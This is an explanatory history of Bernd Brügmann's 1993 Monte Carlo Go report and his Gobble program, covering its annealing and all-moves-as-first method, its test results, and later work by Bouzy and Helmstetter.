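# Bernd Brügmann's "Monte Carlo Go" report and the Gobble program (1993)

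## What problem was Brügmann trying to solve?

In 1993, the German physicist Bernd Brügmann wrote Gobble, a computer program that plays the board game Go. To choose a move, Gobble played hundreds of partly random games from the current position to the end and compared their average results. It contained almost no knowledge of Go beyond the rules. Brügmann's short report *Monte Carlo Go*, dated 9 October 1993, describes the method.

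In a brief profile of Gobble, Brügmann gave two aims besides having fun. He wanted to find the minimum of Go knowledge that a program needs to play reasonably well, and to turn Go from a task for expert reasoning, which computers were bad at, into one for number crunching, which they are good at. Go was a sideline for him. According to the University of Jena's *Prof. Dr. Bernd Brügmann* page, he took his doctorate in physics at Syracuse University in 1993, worked at the Max Planck Institute for Physics in Munich until 1995, and has held the chair of gravitational theory at Jena since 2004. Random sampling was already a tool in his own field. While in Munich, he and Marinari used it in *Monte Carlo simulations of 4d simplicial quantum gravity* to study a model of quantum gravity that physicists can explore numerically.

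### The game

In Go, two players, Black and White, take turns placing a stone on an empty intersection of a grid. A stone stays where it is placed unless it is captured. Its liberties are the empty points next to it along the lines. Adjacent stones of the same colour form a group and share their liberties. A player who fills the last liberty of an enemy stone or group captures it and removes it from the board.

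Much of Go's difficulty comes from that one rule. If a group encloses only a single empty point, called an eye, the opponent can fill all the group's outside liberties, then play in the eye and capture the whole group. Two separate eyes prevent this. A stone played in either eye would have no liberties, and the group would still have a liberty in the other eye, so the usual rules forbid the move. Such a group is alive, meaning it stays on the board to the end unless its owner fills one of the eyes. A group that cannot escape capture is dead, even while its stones are still on the board.

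The game ends when both players pass. Under Chinese counting, which Gobble used, a player's score is the number of their stones on the board plus the number of empty points those stones enclose. The full board has 19 lines in each direction and 361 points. Beginners often use a 9x9 board with 81 points, and so did Gobble.

Amateur ranks start with the kyu grades, whose numbers fall as a player improves. The dan ranks come above 1 kyu, and their numbers rise. Brügmann rated a human beginner with a few games' experience at 30 to 35 kyu, and himself at 13 kyu. When two players differ in strength, the weaker one takes Black and starts with handicap stones on the board.

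### Why the chess method failed

A program with unlimited time could play any such game perfectly using a procedure called minimax. It would follow every possible line to the end, score the final positions, and work backwards, assuming that each player always chooses their own best option. The complete trees of chess and Go are too large for this. *The Expected-Outcome Model of Two-Player Games* (Abramson, 1987) repeats estimates of 10^120 positions for chess and 361 factorial, which is more than 10^650, for Go.

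Chess programs therefore looked ahead a limited number of moves and stopped. They scored the positions they reached with an evaluation function, a rule that gives a position a value without playing it out, and ran minimax on those values as if they were final scores. Alpha-beta pruning let them skip lines of play that could not change the choice of move, so they could search about a third deeper on average. This works in chess because a crude evaluation that adds up the pieces on each side captures most of a position's value.

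In Go it fails on both counts. The tree is too wide, with more than 46 million sequences of just three moves from an empty 19x19 board. Evaluation is a worse problem, because all stones are alike and counting them in the middle of a game is little help. A large group may be worth a great deal or nothing, depending on whether it can make two eyes. David Fotland wrote The Many Faces of Go, one of the strongest commercial Go programs of the time. His paper *Knowledge Representation in The Many Faces of Go* (Fotland, 1993) explains that accurate evaluation is slow because it has to analyse the life and death of groups, and that one misread fight throws off the whole score. A chess program on a personal computer could examine 100,000 positions per move, while Many Faces examined fewer than 100.

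Because the program could examine so few positions, it needed Go knowledge to select which moves to consider. Many Faces had about 30,000 lines of code for playing Go, written by one person part time over ten years. About 2,400 of those lines were devoted to analysing eyes. About 200 rules proposed plausible moves. A database of joseki, the standard sequences for the corners, contained more than 36,000 moves, and several hundred patterns covered common local shapes. Fotland limited the candidate moves to reasonable ones partly so that an error in the evaluation would be less likely to produce a terrible move.

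With this knowledge, Many Faces won the United States computer championships of 1988, 1991 and 1992 and held a rank of 13 kyu. But the knowledge took a lot of work to build and was hard to collect except by hand. Fotland had the program replay professional games and save a pattern wherever it had failed to consider the professional's move. These patterns were much less useful than he had hoped, because many of the moves belonged to difficult fights too big for the 8x8 window or depended on deep reading that the local shape did not show. Klinger (2001) wrote that there was still no known simple evaluation function for Go of the kind that lets a chess program easily beat a beginner.

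Brügmann discovered the Go program Many Faces at the end of 1992 and was fascinated by it. He wrote his own solver for local problems and ran into the usual difficulty of having too many positions to search. He thought the knowledge-based programs were excellent, but he asked a different question, "How would nature play go?", which he meant as a question about optimisation.

### Slow cooling

When a metal cools from liquid to solid, its atoms settle into an arrangement with low energy. If it cools slowly, which is called annealing, billions of atoms form a regular crystal with very nearly the lowest energy possible. If it cools quickly, they get stuck in a disordered arrangement with more energy. The atoms jostle at random, less and less as the temperature drops, and nothing directs them to the crystal.

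Physicists imitate such systems on a computer with Monte Carlo methods, that is, methods that replace an exact calculation with random sampling. Solving the equations of motion for every particle is out of the question. So the program keeps a description of the current arrangement, proposes a small random change, and decides whether to accept it. The small changes must be able, taken together, to reach every possible arrangement. For the decision, Brügmann gives the rule that Nicholas Metropolis and colleagues published in 1953:

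- If the change lowers the energy, accept it.
- If the change raises the energy by an amount ΔE, accept it with probability exp(−ΔE/kT), where T is the temperature and k is Boltzmann's constant, which converts temperature into energy.

The rule always leaves some chance of accepting a step that raises the energy, even a very bad one, but that chance shrinks as the temperature falls. If a step raises the energy by exactly kT, the rule accepts it about 37 times in 100. At half that temperature, it accepts the same step about 13 or 14 times in 100, and at a tenth, roughly once in 22,000.

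Simulated annealing applies this procedure to problems unrelated to metals. The "energy" is whatever one wants to minimise, and the temperature is a number that the program lowers according to a schedule. Simpler methods that accept only improvements get stuck in the nearest local minimum, however shallow it is. Annealing can escape while the temperature is high because it also accepts some steps that increase the energy. Brügmann was clear that annealing is meant for hard problems, and that exact methods work much better for finding the minimum of x².

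His main example was the travelling salesman problem, which asks for the shortest route through N cities. Ten cities have 3,628,800 possible orders, and twenty have more than two billion billion. Annealing starts from any route and makes small changes, either reversing a run of neighbouring cities or moving a run elsewhere in the route. It finds a good approximation in a time that grows only as a small power of N, but it does not guarantee the shortest route.

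The changes are simple to describe, but it also matters that their effects are small. Reversing a run of cities replaces two links of the route and leaves the lengths of the others unchanged. A good route therefore has many neighbours that are nearly as good, and the program can move gradually towards better ones.

### Two players instead of one

Brügmann rejected one obvious way to use randomness in Go, which was to prune the tree by following each move only with a certain probability. He argued that the tree would remain far too large even if a program considered just two moves at each turn, and that choosing those two would take Go knowledge. Two choices per turn over sixty turns give about a billion billion lines of play.

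After finishing his work, Brügmann found that someone had tried the idea in other games. Andrei Grigoriev's *Artificial intelligence or stochastic relaxation* (1991) treats a winning position as the counterpart of the lowest-energy state and proposes annealing in place of exhaustive search. Grigoriev grew game trees at random, lowered the temperature with depth, and reported success in Gomoku and Renju, where players try to get five stones in a row. He suggested the method might also be useful in Go. Brügmann doubted this because of the size of the tree, but he offered his doubt as a conjecture, had not tested it, and said he would not mind being wrong.

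His own starting point was to optimise entire games. In what is now called a playout, a program quickly plays a game from a given position to its end, choosing moves wholly or partly at random, and then scores the result. This avoids the slow part of Go evaluation, which was judging whether a group in the middle of the board will live. By the end of the game the group has either lived or been removed, so counting gives an exact score for that game, though a random game may not be informative about good play.

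Go differs from the salesman's problem because it has two lists, Black's moves and White's, and the two players want opposite things. Suppose Black plans a sequence of moves and swaps the fifth with the sixth. This looks as small a change as swapping two cities on the salesman's route, but White sees a different position after Black's fifth move and may answer in a different place. That answer may kill the group on which the rest of Black's plan depended, and the best play for both sides can change completely from that point on.

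Brügmann illustrated the consequence with a numbered list of all the orders in which Black might play. If White always replies as well as possible, the values along that list would probably look like random numbers. Annealing needs neighbouring arrangements to have related values. Otherwise, a small change to a good plan is no more promising than a plan chosen at random, and slow cooling gains nothing. Brügmann therefore had to find a way to describe a two-player game so that small changes would again have small effects.

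### Abramson's random games

The other half of the idea, judging a position by playouts, already had a history. Abramson (1990), in *Expected-outcome*, proposed that the proper value of a position is the average result of the game if both sides play at random from there on. The work went back to a doctoral thesis at Columbia University and to a conference paper, both of 1987. In symbols, the value of a position G is

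EO(G) = Σ V(leaf) · P(leaf),

where the sum runs over all the final positions that can follow from G, V is the result of each, and P is the chance that random play arrives there. The chances are usually unequal. Abramson gives the case of a position with two possible moves, one leading to a single loss and the other to two possible wins. Two of the three endings are wins, yet the value is one half, since random play takes each of the two moves half the time.

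*A Model of Two-Player Evaluation Functions* (Abramson and Korf, 1987) gave two reasons why random play should be a guide to good play. First, once look-ahead stops, a program has no further information about what will happen, so random play is the only practical assumption. Second, a strong position ought to bring more wins than a weak one whoever is playing, including someone who moves at random. The second reason is plausible but has an obvious gap. If the opponent has forty replies and only one is crushing, that reply hardly changes the random average, but a competent opponent will play it every time. Abramson conceded that the model gives up the defensive edge of assuming a perfect opponent, and held that only experiments could settle how much this weakens play in a particular game.

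Abramson's experiments used tic-tac-toe and Othello, a game in which players capture lines of discs by enclosing and flipping them. On small boards, Abramson could compute the averages exactly. For 6x6 Othello, he took ten positions with twelve empty squares and examined every possible continuation. Across the Othello tests, the random-play values led to about a third as many mistakes as a conventional evaluation function that gave each type of square a fixed weight.

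The full 8x8 game was too large to compute exact values, so the program sampled random games, and its strength depended heavily on the number of samples. With at most 256 per estimate, it only matched the conventional function, with 189 wins, 191 losses and 20 draws. With up to 1,024, it won 48 games out of 50. Neither side used any look-ahead, and the opponent was a competent function but well below the best of the day. Abramson and Korf reported that the stronger sampler often needed as much as an hour for one move, while its opponent needed two seconds at most. They called this prohibitive and went on to use the samples to tune a fast conventional evaluation function.

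Abramson's work closely resembles Gobble, but no document shows that it reached Brügmann. In his report, Brügmann cites Grigoriev but not Abramson, and asks readers for any references on annealing in game trees. In a later note on Gobble, he wrote that he did not know of any similar work for other games. In *Monte-Carlo Go Developments* (2004), Bouzy and Helmstetter, who drew on both Abramson and Brügmann, name Abramson's 6x6 Othello as the earlier trial of random games and Brügmann as the first to develop a Go program based on them.

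In Abramson's model, both players move at random throughout, and the average result measures the position. Brügmann wanted the players to improve while the games were running, with each side settling on moves that did well against the other. He needed annealing to do this.

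## How did Gobble choose a move?

Changing one move in a planned sequence could make all the planned replies unsuitable, so Brügmann gave up planning sequences. In Gobble, each player has a list of all the points on the board, ranked by urgency, and at each turn plays the first one that is legal. The list doesn't tie any move to a particular turn.

Suppose Black's list begins a, b, c, d, e and White's begins b, a, d. Black plays a and White plays b. Black's next choice, b, is occupied, so Black plays c. White skips a and plays d, then Black skips d and plays e. If b and c swap places in Black's list, the game is the same. If a and b swap places instead, Black gets b and White gets a, but the next three moves stay the same. Most small changes to a list therefore have small effects, at least until a capture occurs.

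Brügmann only hoped that annealing could cope with changes of this kind. His reason was that some moves are good whenever a player makes them. Suppose a black stone on a certain point makes a black group live, and a white stone there kills it. Playouts in which Black plays there first will then end better for Black by roughly the value of the group, whether that happens on turn 3 or turn 30. Go teachers tell beginners to look for the biggest move on the board, and this advice works because fights in different areas are often nearly independent, much more so than in chess. Brügmann called it a rule of thumb, since separate areas do affect each other and it matters who keeps the initiative.

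### The procedure

Gobble counted every result as Black's lead in points, so Black wanted high averages and White low ones. Brügmann's report and the later survey by Bouzy and Cazenave (2001) describe the same loop:

1. Give every point an average of zero for each player.
2. Sort each player's list by these averages, best first.
3. Disturb the order of each list slightly at random. This is the annealing step.
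4. From the current position, play a game to the end, with each player always taking the first legal point on their list.
5. Count the score.
6. For each point, add the result to the average of the player who was first to occupy it, whenever that happened.
7. Go back to step 2. After several hundred playouts, play the move at the top of the mover's list.

If Black wins the playout in the example above by 7 points, the 7 goes into Black's averages for a, c and e, where it counts in favour of those moves, and into White's averages for b and d, where it counts against them. After a capture, a player may place a second stone on the same point, but only the first one counts.

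As the playouts accumulate, a move rises in Black's list if it does well against White's current list, and White's list changes in response. Brügmann expected this to produce perfect play against a "dumb opponent" if the cooling was slow enough. The opponent's strength would depend on how much information the program took from each game. The program might have learned more from playing a strong human, but only the program itself was available to play hundreds of games for each move.

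### The rule about eyes

In a random game of Go, players who must keep placing stones will sooner or later fill their own eyes and lose the group, leaving empty points where both sides start again. Bouzy and Helmstetter explain that without a rule against filling one's own eyes, no group would ever be permanently alive and the random games would not end.

Gobble passed only if it had no legal move or if every legal move would reduce one of its groups from two eyes to one. The playout ended when both sides had to pass. By then they had filled nearly everything except eyes, and the program counted the board.

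Brügmann defined an eye as a point whose direct neighbours are all of one colour, with at most one enemy stone on its diagonal neighbours, or none if the point is on the edge or in a corner. The diagonals matter because they can link the surrounding stones. If the opponent holds too many of them, the point is a false eye, meaning that part of the group can come under attack and the owner may have to fill the point to save those stones.

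Brügmann admitted that his definition of an eye was oversimplified. The main exception is seki, a standoff in which two opposing groups share liberties and whoever fills one first is captured. Human players leave such groups alone, and both live. Gobble could not pass while it had another legal move, so one side eventually had to break the standoff. Another simple definition, used in one of Bouzy and Helmstetter's programs, had a different flaw. It counted a point as an eye only if a single connected string surrounded it, so the program sometimes filled real eyes surrounded by two strings.

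Brügmann claimed to have used almost no Go knowledge, which depends partly on whether this rule counts. He pointed out that a mathematical version of Go already had an equivalent rule, under which groups with two true eyes become immortal. He also thought that the program could discover the rule if it were free to pass, though very inefficiently. His better argument is that a program that plays at random, except that it doesn't kill its own living groups, is still worse than 50 kyu, far below a human beginner. The rule makes playouts possible, but it isn't enough to make a program play well.

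### Cooling the lists

After sorting a list, Gobble went through it once from best to worst. At each step it swapped two neighbouring moves with probability p_swap. A move that had just dropped one place was then the upper move of the next pair, so it could drop again. Brügmann gives the probability of a drop of n places as

p(n) = (p_swap)^n = exp(−n/T), where T = −1/ln(p_swap).

T acts as the temperature. If p_swap is 0.5, T is about 1.44 and the probability that the top move falls at least three places is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.125. If p_swap is 0.1, T is about 0.43 and that probability is 0.001.

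Gobble lowered p_swap to zero in equal steps over the playouts. It then played a few more games with p_swap at zero so that the lists could settle into the nearest local optimum. Throughout, it played a few percent of all moves at random to avoid long or endless loops of captures.

In one sweep, a move could fall many places on the list but rise by only one, so the first move on a disturbed list was always one of the two with the best current averages. Each playout began with one of those two moves, apart from the occasional random move. Gobble tried the other points later in the game, and it could learn about them only because it gave credit for later moves too.

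Brügmann noted that "this is not the Metropolis algorithm", in which the probability of accepting a worse change depends on how much worse it is. Gobble used only rank, so two neighbours on the list changed places with the same probability whether their averages differed by a tenth of a point or by ten points. Brügmann had first proposed making the probability depend on the difference in value, but with so few playouts this did not seem to matter.

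Gobble played one game with each disturbed list and then sorted again, without accepting or rejecting the list. Bouzy and Helmstetter call Gobble's version of annealing "not classical" for another reason. In ordinary annealing, the value of an arrangement depends only on that arrangement, as the length of a route depends only on the route. Gobble's averages also contained the results of every earlier pair of lists, including the nearly arbitrary ones from the start. Bouzy and Helmstetter later found that cooling gave no significant gain over a fixed temperature.

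Some later descriptions miss these differences. In *Monte Carlo Strategies for Computer Go*, Chaslot, Saito and colleagues credit Brügmann with bringing simulated annealing to Go, but describe a Metropolis-style procedure that keeps or undoes each random move according to its value. Gobble did not use this procedure, though it is a reasonable way to apply annealing to Go.

### Credit for every move

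Step 6 of the procedure later became known as all-moves-as-first, or AMAF, because it treats each move in a playout as if the player had made it first. In *All-Moves-As-First Heuristics in Monte-Carlo Go* (2009), Helmbold and Parker-Wood credit Brügmann with the first description.

AMAF mattered because the error of an average shrinks slowly as more games are played. If single results vary by σ points around their mean, the average of n independent results has an error of about σ/√n, so halving the error takes four times as many games. In Brügmann's example, results fluctuate by 100 points, so the program would have to play about 10,000 games to find a move's value to within one point. He developed Gobble on a PC with a 286 processor, which took about a minute to play several hundred games.

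A rough calculation can show how much AMAF helped, though only as an illustration. It assumes 500 playouts from an empty 9x9 board, which has 81 possible first moves, and a spread of 45 points per game, the figure Bouzy and Helmstetter give for their own random games before the endgame.

| Method | Playouts per move | Approximate error |
|---|---|---|
| Each playout counts only for its first move | 500/81, about 6 | 45/√6, about 18 points |
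| Each playout counts for every point the player was first to occupy | about 250 | 45/√250, about 3 points |

The 250 in the second row comes from Bouzy and Helmstetter's observation that in random games each player gets to a given point first about half the time. Reaching an error of 3 points without AMAF would take 81 × 250 = 20,250 playouts. At 500 playouts a minute, one move would take about 40 minutes.

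The assumptions are loose, since Gobble's playouts were neither fully random nor independent of each other, but the calculation agrees with an estimate in the 1993 report. After 10,000 playouts from the empty board, Brügmann noticed that intersections which should be equal by symmetry had slightly different averages, and he put the error at about 0.6 points. The calculation gives 45/√5,000, or 0.64.

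Chaslot and colleagues describe AMAF as an approximation that Brügmann made for lack of computing power. Slow hardware did make it valuable, but the priority lists also required it, because a list that ranks each point once for the whole game needs one value for that point, regardless of when it is played.

### What AMAF ignores

The drawback of AMAF is that it ignores when a player made a move. On the empty board, Gobble gave the centre point a value of 5.2 for Black. This was the average over all playouts in which Black played there before White, however late in the game, rather than only those that Black opened there.

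Gelly and Silver (2011), in *Monte-Carlo Tree Search and Rapid Action Value Estimation in Computer Go*, write the distinction as an equation. Let Q(a) be the expected result if the player makes move a immediately, and Q̃(a) the expected result given that the player makes it at any point from now on. Then

Q̃(a) = Q(a) + B(a),

where B(a) is the bias. More playouts reduce the random error in the estimate of Q̃(a), but they do nothing to B(a). *Learning to Play* (2026), a text on reinforcement learning and games, calls the cost of AMAF a loss of precision, but bias is the more exact word. An imprecise average improves with more games, whereas a biased one settles on the wrong number.

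The bias should be small in a case that Helmbold and Parker-Wood consider, where both players choose uniformly among the legal moves during playouts and nobody captures anything. One player's moves could then come in any other order and still lead to the same final position, with roughly the same probability, so the result is about as informative about that player's tenth move as about the first. Cazenave (2025) notes in *Monte Carlo Permutation Search* that every such reordering does reach the same final position in Hex, where players take turns claiming cells and never remove a stone.

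Gobble met neither condition. Go has captures, and Gobble's players followed their lists instead of choosing uniformly, so some orders were much more likely than others. In a close fight, a nearby stone can make a move pointless or vital, and distant stones can matter too. Gelly and Silver mention the ladder, a zigzag chase across the board that normally ends in capture. A single stone in its path, even in the opposite corner, can save the fleeing group and completely change the value of starting the chase.

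In an extreme case from one of Brügmann's test positions, White had just placed a stone, and Gobble valued a black move on the same intersection at about 40 points, even though Black could not legally play there. That value was an average over only the playouts in which Black had first captured the white stone, and Black was probably already doing well in those.

Bouzy and Helmstetter identified a less obvious bias. Each player is the first to play at a given point in about half the playouts, so the overall average lies about midway between the average when Black takes the point and the average when White does. How far a point stands out in Black's list therefore reflects the difference between the two outcomes, not just what Black gains by playing there. This usually does little harm, because a point that is valuable to one side is often valuable to the other. Brügmann relied on the same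 effect in his example of the group that lives or dies. But AMAF can mislead a program about points that are good for White and bad for Black.

Sorting the lists gave partial protection. Moves with good averages came early in the playouts, while the position still resembled the real one, and poorly rated moves came near the end, when they hardly affected the result. This made the averages at the top of the list more reliable than those at the bottom, and the top averages matter most when choosing a move. Helmbold and Parker-Wood's experiments with a later kind of program also found that early random moves in a playout were better evidence than late ones.

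### Strategies A and B

Brügmann called the basic procedure strategy A. In his test games, it ran 500 to 1,000 playouts and then played the top move on the list.

The ranking was unstable even with more playouts. Brügmann evaluated one position twice, with 2,000 playouts each time. The average value shifted by 2 points, and only one move appeared in the top six both times. Still, the top six always seemed to include one or two objectively good moves, so Strategy A could produce a useful shortlist but could not reliably pick the best move from it.

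Brügmann designed Strategy B to make that choice. In one version, Gobble ran 400 playouts to find the four best moves, then another 400 from the position after each of them. Another version tested three moves and used 500 playouts per evaluation. Both versions used a total of 2,000 playouts to choose a move.

This removed part of the timing problem. Every playout in the second stage began after the candidate move, so none of the results came from games in which the player made that move on turn 50. With a spread of 45 points, 400 results give an error of a little over 2 points. AMAF still shaped the lists inside each playout and selected the shortlist, so a strong move that had a poor AMAF average never reached the second stage.

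### Higher orders

Strategy A used what Brügmann called a zeroth-order method, which gives each point one value for each player and so cannot represent a move that is good only as the answer to another move. A first-order method would store the average value of a move after a particular other move had been played. A second-order method would take two earlier moves into account, and so on. In the limit, the stored averages would contain the complete game, and the method would become an exhaustive tree search, which Brügmann described as working perfectly but inefficiently.

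The obstacle was again the number of playouts. A 9x9 board has 81 × 80 = 6,480 ordered pairs of different points. Suppose White plays first on one given point in half the playouts, Black plays first on another in half, and White's move comes earlier in half of the playouts where both happen. Then only one playout in eight, or about 62 out of 500, would bear on that pair. With a spread of 45 points in the scores, the error would rise from about 3 points for a single move to nearly 6 for the pair. Each further condition would leave fewer relevant playouts. Brügmann could run only a few hundred playouts, so he postponed the higher orders.

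Cazenave has since tested a statistic similar to the higher orders, which averages the playouts that contain a given set of earlier moves in any order. He credits Gobble with AMAF but traces this kind of statistic to a method he published in 2006, so there is no documented evidence that it came from the higher orders.

Gobble never built a search tree and kept only two lists of points and their averages. Bouzy and Cazenave write that it worked on the same principle as Grigoriev's Gomoku program, but that program built trees of positions. Gelly and Silver's term, "ordered simulation", describes Gobble's method more accurately. Strategy B looked at the positions one move ahead but did not branch again on the opponent's replies. Gobble kept no record of the positions within a playout, so it could not learn that a move was good in one of them and bad in another.

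## How well did Gobble play, and why did so little follow for ten years?

Brügmann began with the empty 9x9 board and printed the average score that Gobble had reached, after 10,000 playouts, for a black stone on each point. The averages ran from 0.9 points in one corner to 5.3 beside the centre, and no point on the edge came above 3.4. Human beginners also learn that the edge is a poor place to start, but nobody had programmed this rule into Gobble. The size of the averages is less informative than their pattern. Brügmann noted that the first move should be worth more than 5 points, and that Gobble's figure was only the advantage the program could get from moving first.

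### Twenty games

To measure Gobble's strength, Brügmann had it play twenty 9x9 games against Many Faces of Go. He used an older, free version that Fotland rated at 16 kyu, set to medium strength. Gobble always played Black and received handicap stones. Brügmann ran the games in four series of five, covering both strategies at different handicaps.

Strategy A, which played the top move after a single batch of playouts, needed a three-stone handicap to have a chance of winning. Strategy B, which used further playouts to compare the best few moves, was about one stone stronger. Brügmann rated Gobble with strategy B at about 25 kyu, stronger than a human beginner at 30 to 35 kyu.

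Five games per series is very few. When two players are equally strong, one of them will win at least four of the five games in three series out of eight, on average. Brügmann also doubled the number of playouts for the last two games of one series, so those five games did not all test the same version. He wrote that the sample gave only a rough overview. But he listed every game he had had time to play, except a few that he used to adjust the settings, so he had not picked out the good results.

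The 25-kyu rating is less certain than the handicap results. On a full board, one stone makes up for about one rank, so a program that needs two stones against a 16-kyu opponent would be about 18 kyu. Brügmann placed Gobble seven ranks lower, presumably because a stone counts for more on a small board, but he gave no conversion rate. He also reported no games against human beginners. Still, with a handicap of two or three stones, Gobble could sometimes beat a serious program despite having almost no Go knowledge, which a program playing random moves could hardly have done.

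### How Gobble won and lost

Gobble built a strong position in the centre while Many Faces took territory along the borders. Gobble won only when it cut off and killed one of its opponent's groups. Otherwise, Many Faces won on territory.

Brügmann went through one game against Many Faces in detail, which Gobble won by 9 points with strategy B and two handicap stones. Several of Gobble's early moves connected stones that were already close together. Connected groups with many liberties survived more often in the playouts than scattered stones, so these moves had good averages. Many Faces, playing White, was far ahead by move 26, but it lost the game with an uncharacteristically poor 32nd move, which Gobble punished.

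Gobble rated its reply at 20.2 points and many other moves at about 15. Brügmann thought the gap could only mean that the program wrongly counted some white stones in the corner as dead, and so had found a good move partly through a mistake. The averages before White's error contained the same mistake.

Later in the game, Gobble made one pointless threat after another. Many were ataris, moves that threaten to capture stones on the next turn. Any competent player answers them, but the partly random opponent in Gobble's playouts sometimes didn't. Suppose a threat would capture 20 points and White fails to answer it in three playouts out of ten. The threat then seems to gain 6 points on average, so Gobble would choose it over a border move that safely gains 4, even though a real opponent would answer and the threat would gain nothing. Brügmann called these threats the most important reason why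 Gobble lost in the endgame, and said it also consistently underrated moves that defended the borders. When no such threats were left, Gobble's averages were accurate enough for it to find even small gains.

### Brügmann's suggestions and Gobble 1.5

Brügmann thought exact search was much better than annealing wherever it was possible, as in reading a ladder, and he did not present pure annealing as the best way to program Go. He also proposed a library of patterns to help with the borders. The program could use the patterns to choose between moves with similar averages. If matching was fast enough, it could also use them during the playouts, where stronger play would make the results more representative.

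Brügmann also pointed out that the method suited parallel computers, because separate machines can play separate games. He knew of a class project at Berkeley to design a chip for generating moves and matching patterns, the two tasks that would take up most of such a program's time. He left open whether the method would work on larger boards.

A new ladder on which Go programs challenged each other prompted Brügmann to make two additions to Gobble in version 1.5, of December 1994. One was an influence function, which estimates how strongly the stones affect the empty points around them, and was meant to help Gobble claim territory early in the game. The other was a library of 4x4 patterns from a few thousand games by players of at least 1 dan on the Internet Go Server. Brügmann described the patterns as a way to choose between moves that annealing had already rated well, and did not mention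 using them inside the playouts. He called both additions primitive, and his description of the new version has no match results.

### Who read the report?

Brügmann wrote the 1993 report for the readers of *Computer Go*, a magazine for Go programmers. He thanked the referees of an autumn 1993 symposium on games run by the AAAI, an American association for artificial intelligence, which suggests that he had submitted the work there but doesn't show that it was accepted. Andersen (1993) listed the report as "unpublished?" in *Reference list*, a message asking a mailing list for help with sources on learning strategic games. The message was sent on 18 November 1993, less than six weeks after the date on the report.

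People could still download it from a public file server, whose address Schraudolph, Dayan and Sejnowski gave in *Temporal Difference Learning of Position Evaluation in the Game of Go*. They wrote that Brügmann had shown that an approach without Go knowledge could work in principle, and called Gobble's play "respectable (though inefficient)". They avoided hand-written knowledge themselves by training neural networks to predict the final state of the board. After 3,000 training games, a small network could reliably beat Many Faces at a low playing level. Researchers who wanted to avoid writing thousands of rules therefore had an alternative to playouts.

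Bouzy and Cazenave (2001) gave Gobble a section in *Computer Go*. They called its performance "amazing" for such a simple program and were sure that others could improve the approach. Their introduction claims that a very simple program of this kind beats classical, much more complex programs on 9x9 boards. Brügmann's games do not support that claim, because Gobble needed handicap stones to compete. The section on Gobble mentions the stones, but the phrase "giving/receiving" leaves it unclear which program had them. Bouzy and Cazenave did not include Monte Carlo methods in their list of current research directions in computer Go.

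Aske Plaat writes in *Learning to Play* that the field generally considered the attempt a curiosity and that not much happened with Monte Carlo Go for ten years. He cites no reactions from the time, and the two known responses from specialists, in the neural-network paper and the survey, were both friendly. The ten-year gap is easier to confirm, because Bouzy and Helmstetter discussed only two authors, Abramson and Brügmann, when they reviewed earlier Monte Carlo work on games in which both players see everything.

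### Why did so little follow?

Gobble's weak play is the most directly supported explanation for why so little followed. Plaat notes that the hand-crafted programs of the time performed better, and Brügmann wrote that he had not seen many Go programs play worse than Gobble. A programmer who wanted to win tournaments had little reason to start over with a method based on random games.

Slow hardware limited the tests and led Brügmann to postpone the higher-order methods. It can explain why Gobble was weak in 1993, but not why nobody published a serious new attempt in, say, 1998. Brügmann reported that an IBM workstation could run several hundred playouts in a few seconds, compared with a minute on his PC. On the workstation, 10,000 playouts would have taken a couple of minutes, and computers became faster every year.

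The report was not published in a journal, and ten years later Bouzy and Helmstetter were still citing a file server for it. This may have kept it from researchers outside computer Go, though that is an inference. Informal publication was normal within the field. Schraudolph and colleagues, for example, list Fotland's paper on Many Faces as a manuscript on the same server as Brügmann's.

Brügmann's profession may also have mattered. Go was only a sideline for him, and his profile of Gobble lists no version after 1.5. A computer scientist with students would plausibly have continued the work, but no source says so.

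The idea may also have seemed odd. Bouzy and Helmstetter remark that random sampling is natural in games such as poker and Scrabble, where a player has to guess at hidden information, and less natural where everything is visible, though they do not offer this as a reason for the delay. Brügmann also made simulated annealing the main idea, and readers described the program in those terms, so anyone who doubted that annealing suited Go might have dismissed the averaging of playouts along with it. Both explanations are inferences, but Bouzy and Helmstetter later showed that averaging and annealing could be separated.

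### Olga and Oleg

In 2003, Bruno Bouzy and Bernard Helmstetter, at two universities in Paris, tested Brügmann's ideas one at a time. Bouzy knew Gobble from the survey and had written Indigo, a Go program with a lot of hand-written knowledge. He then wrote Olga, which had very little. Helmstetter wrote Oleg to reproduce Brügmann's experiments.

Olga and Oleg both started from Abramson's method, which was simpler than Gobble's. The program tried each legal move, followed it with playouts that were completely random except that they left eyes unfilled, and chose the move with the best average result. On a 2 GHz computer, Olga ran 7,000 playouts a second and Oleg 10,000, roughly a thousand times as many as Brügmann's PC ran.

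To test a feature, they played 100 games on the 9x9 board between a version with it and a version without it, each taking Black in half of them. The standard deviation of a single result was about 15 points, so the standard error of the 100-game average was 15/√100 = 1.5 points. Differences of less than about 3 points could easily be due to chance.

AMAF cut the time for a game from more than two hours to five minutes, but it lost to the slower method by 13.7 points per game, according to Bouzy and Helmstetter's own version of *Developments on Monte Carlo Go*. They also tried another shortcut, progressive pruning, which counted only the first move of each playout and stopped testing a move once it was clearly worse than another. Progressive pruning took ten minutes a game and beat AMAF by 4 points.

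Oleg's results also show that faster computers would have helped Gobble, but with sharply diminishing returns. With AMAF and 1,000 playouts per move, the upper end of what Gobble used for strategy A, Oleg lost by an average of 12.7 points to a version with 10,000. Going from 10,000 to 100,000 gained only another 3.2 points. One likely reason is the bias of AMAF, which extra playouts do not reduce.

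### Temperature without annealing

Oleg replaced Gobble's priority lists with a random choice at each move of a playout. It chose each legal move with a probability proportional to exp(Kv), where v is the move's current average and K is the inverse of the temperature. All moves are equally likely if K is zero, and the program nearly always plays the move with the best average so far if K is very large.

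Against a version with K = 2, completely random playouts (K = 0) lost by 8.1 points. Some preference for good moves helped, probably because the best moves then came early in the playouts and got more accurate averages. Too much preference hurt, as K = 20 lost by 11.3 points. Bouzy and Helmstetter chose K = 5 as best, though its lead of 2.6 points over K = 2 was within the margin of error. The extra calculation also slowed Oleg to about 2,000 playouts a second.

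Next they tested annealing by raising K from 0 to 5 as the playouts went on, which is equivalent to lowering the temperature. This version beat a constant K = 5 by 1.6 points, which they judged not significant. They had supposed that annealing was meant to help the program read ahead, but Oleg still made the same kinds of tactical blunders with it. The experiment did not reproduce Gobble exactly, because Gobble changed the order of moves in ranked lists instead of using exp(Kv). It did show that a program could use Brügmann's playouts and averages without a cooling schedule.

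They also played Oleg against Vegos, a program by Kaminski built on Gobble's ideas that used annealing. Oleg, which kept the temperature constant, won by an average of 7.5 points over twenty games. They took this as further reason to doubt that annealing was crucial, but the evidence is weak because the two programs could have differed in many other ways.

### Looking two moves ahead

Random playouts overrate moves that work only if the opponent fails to answer, as Gobble's threats had shown. The obvious remedy was to run minimax two moves deep, scoring each reply by the average result of the playouts that followed it.

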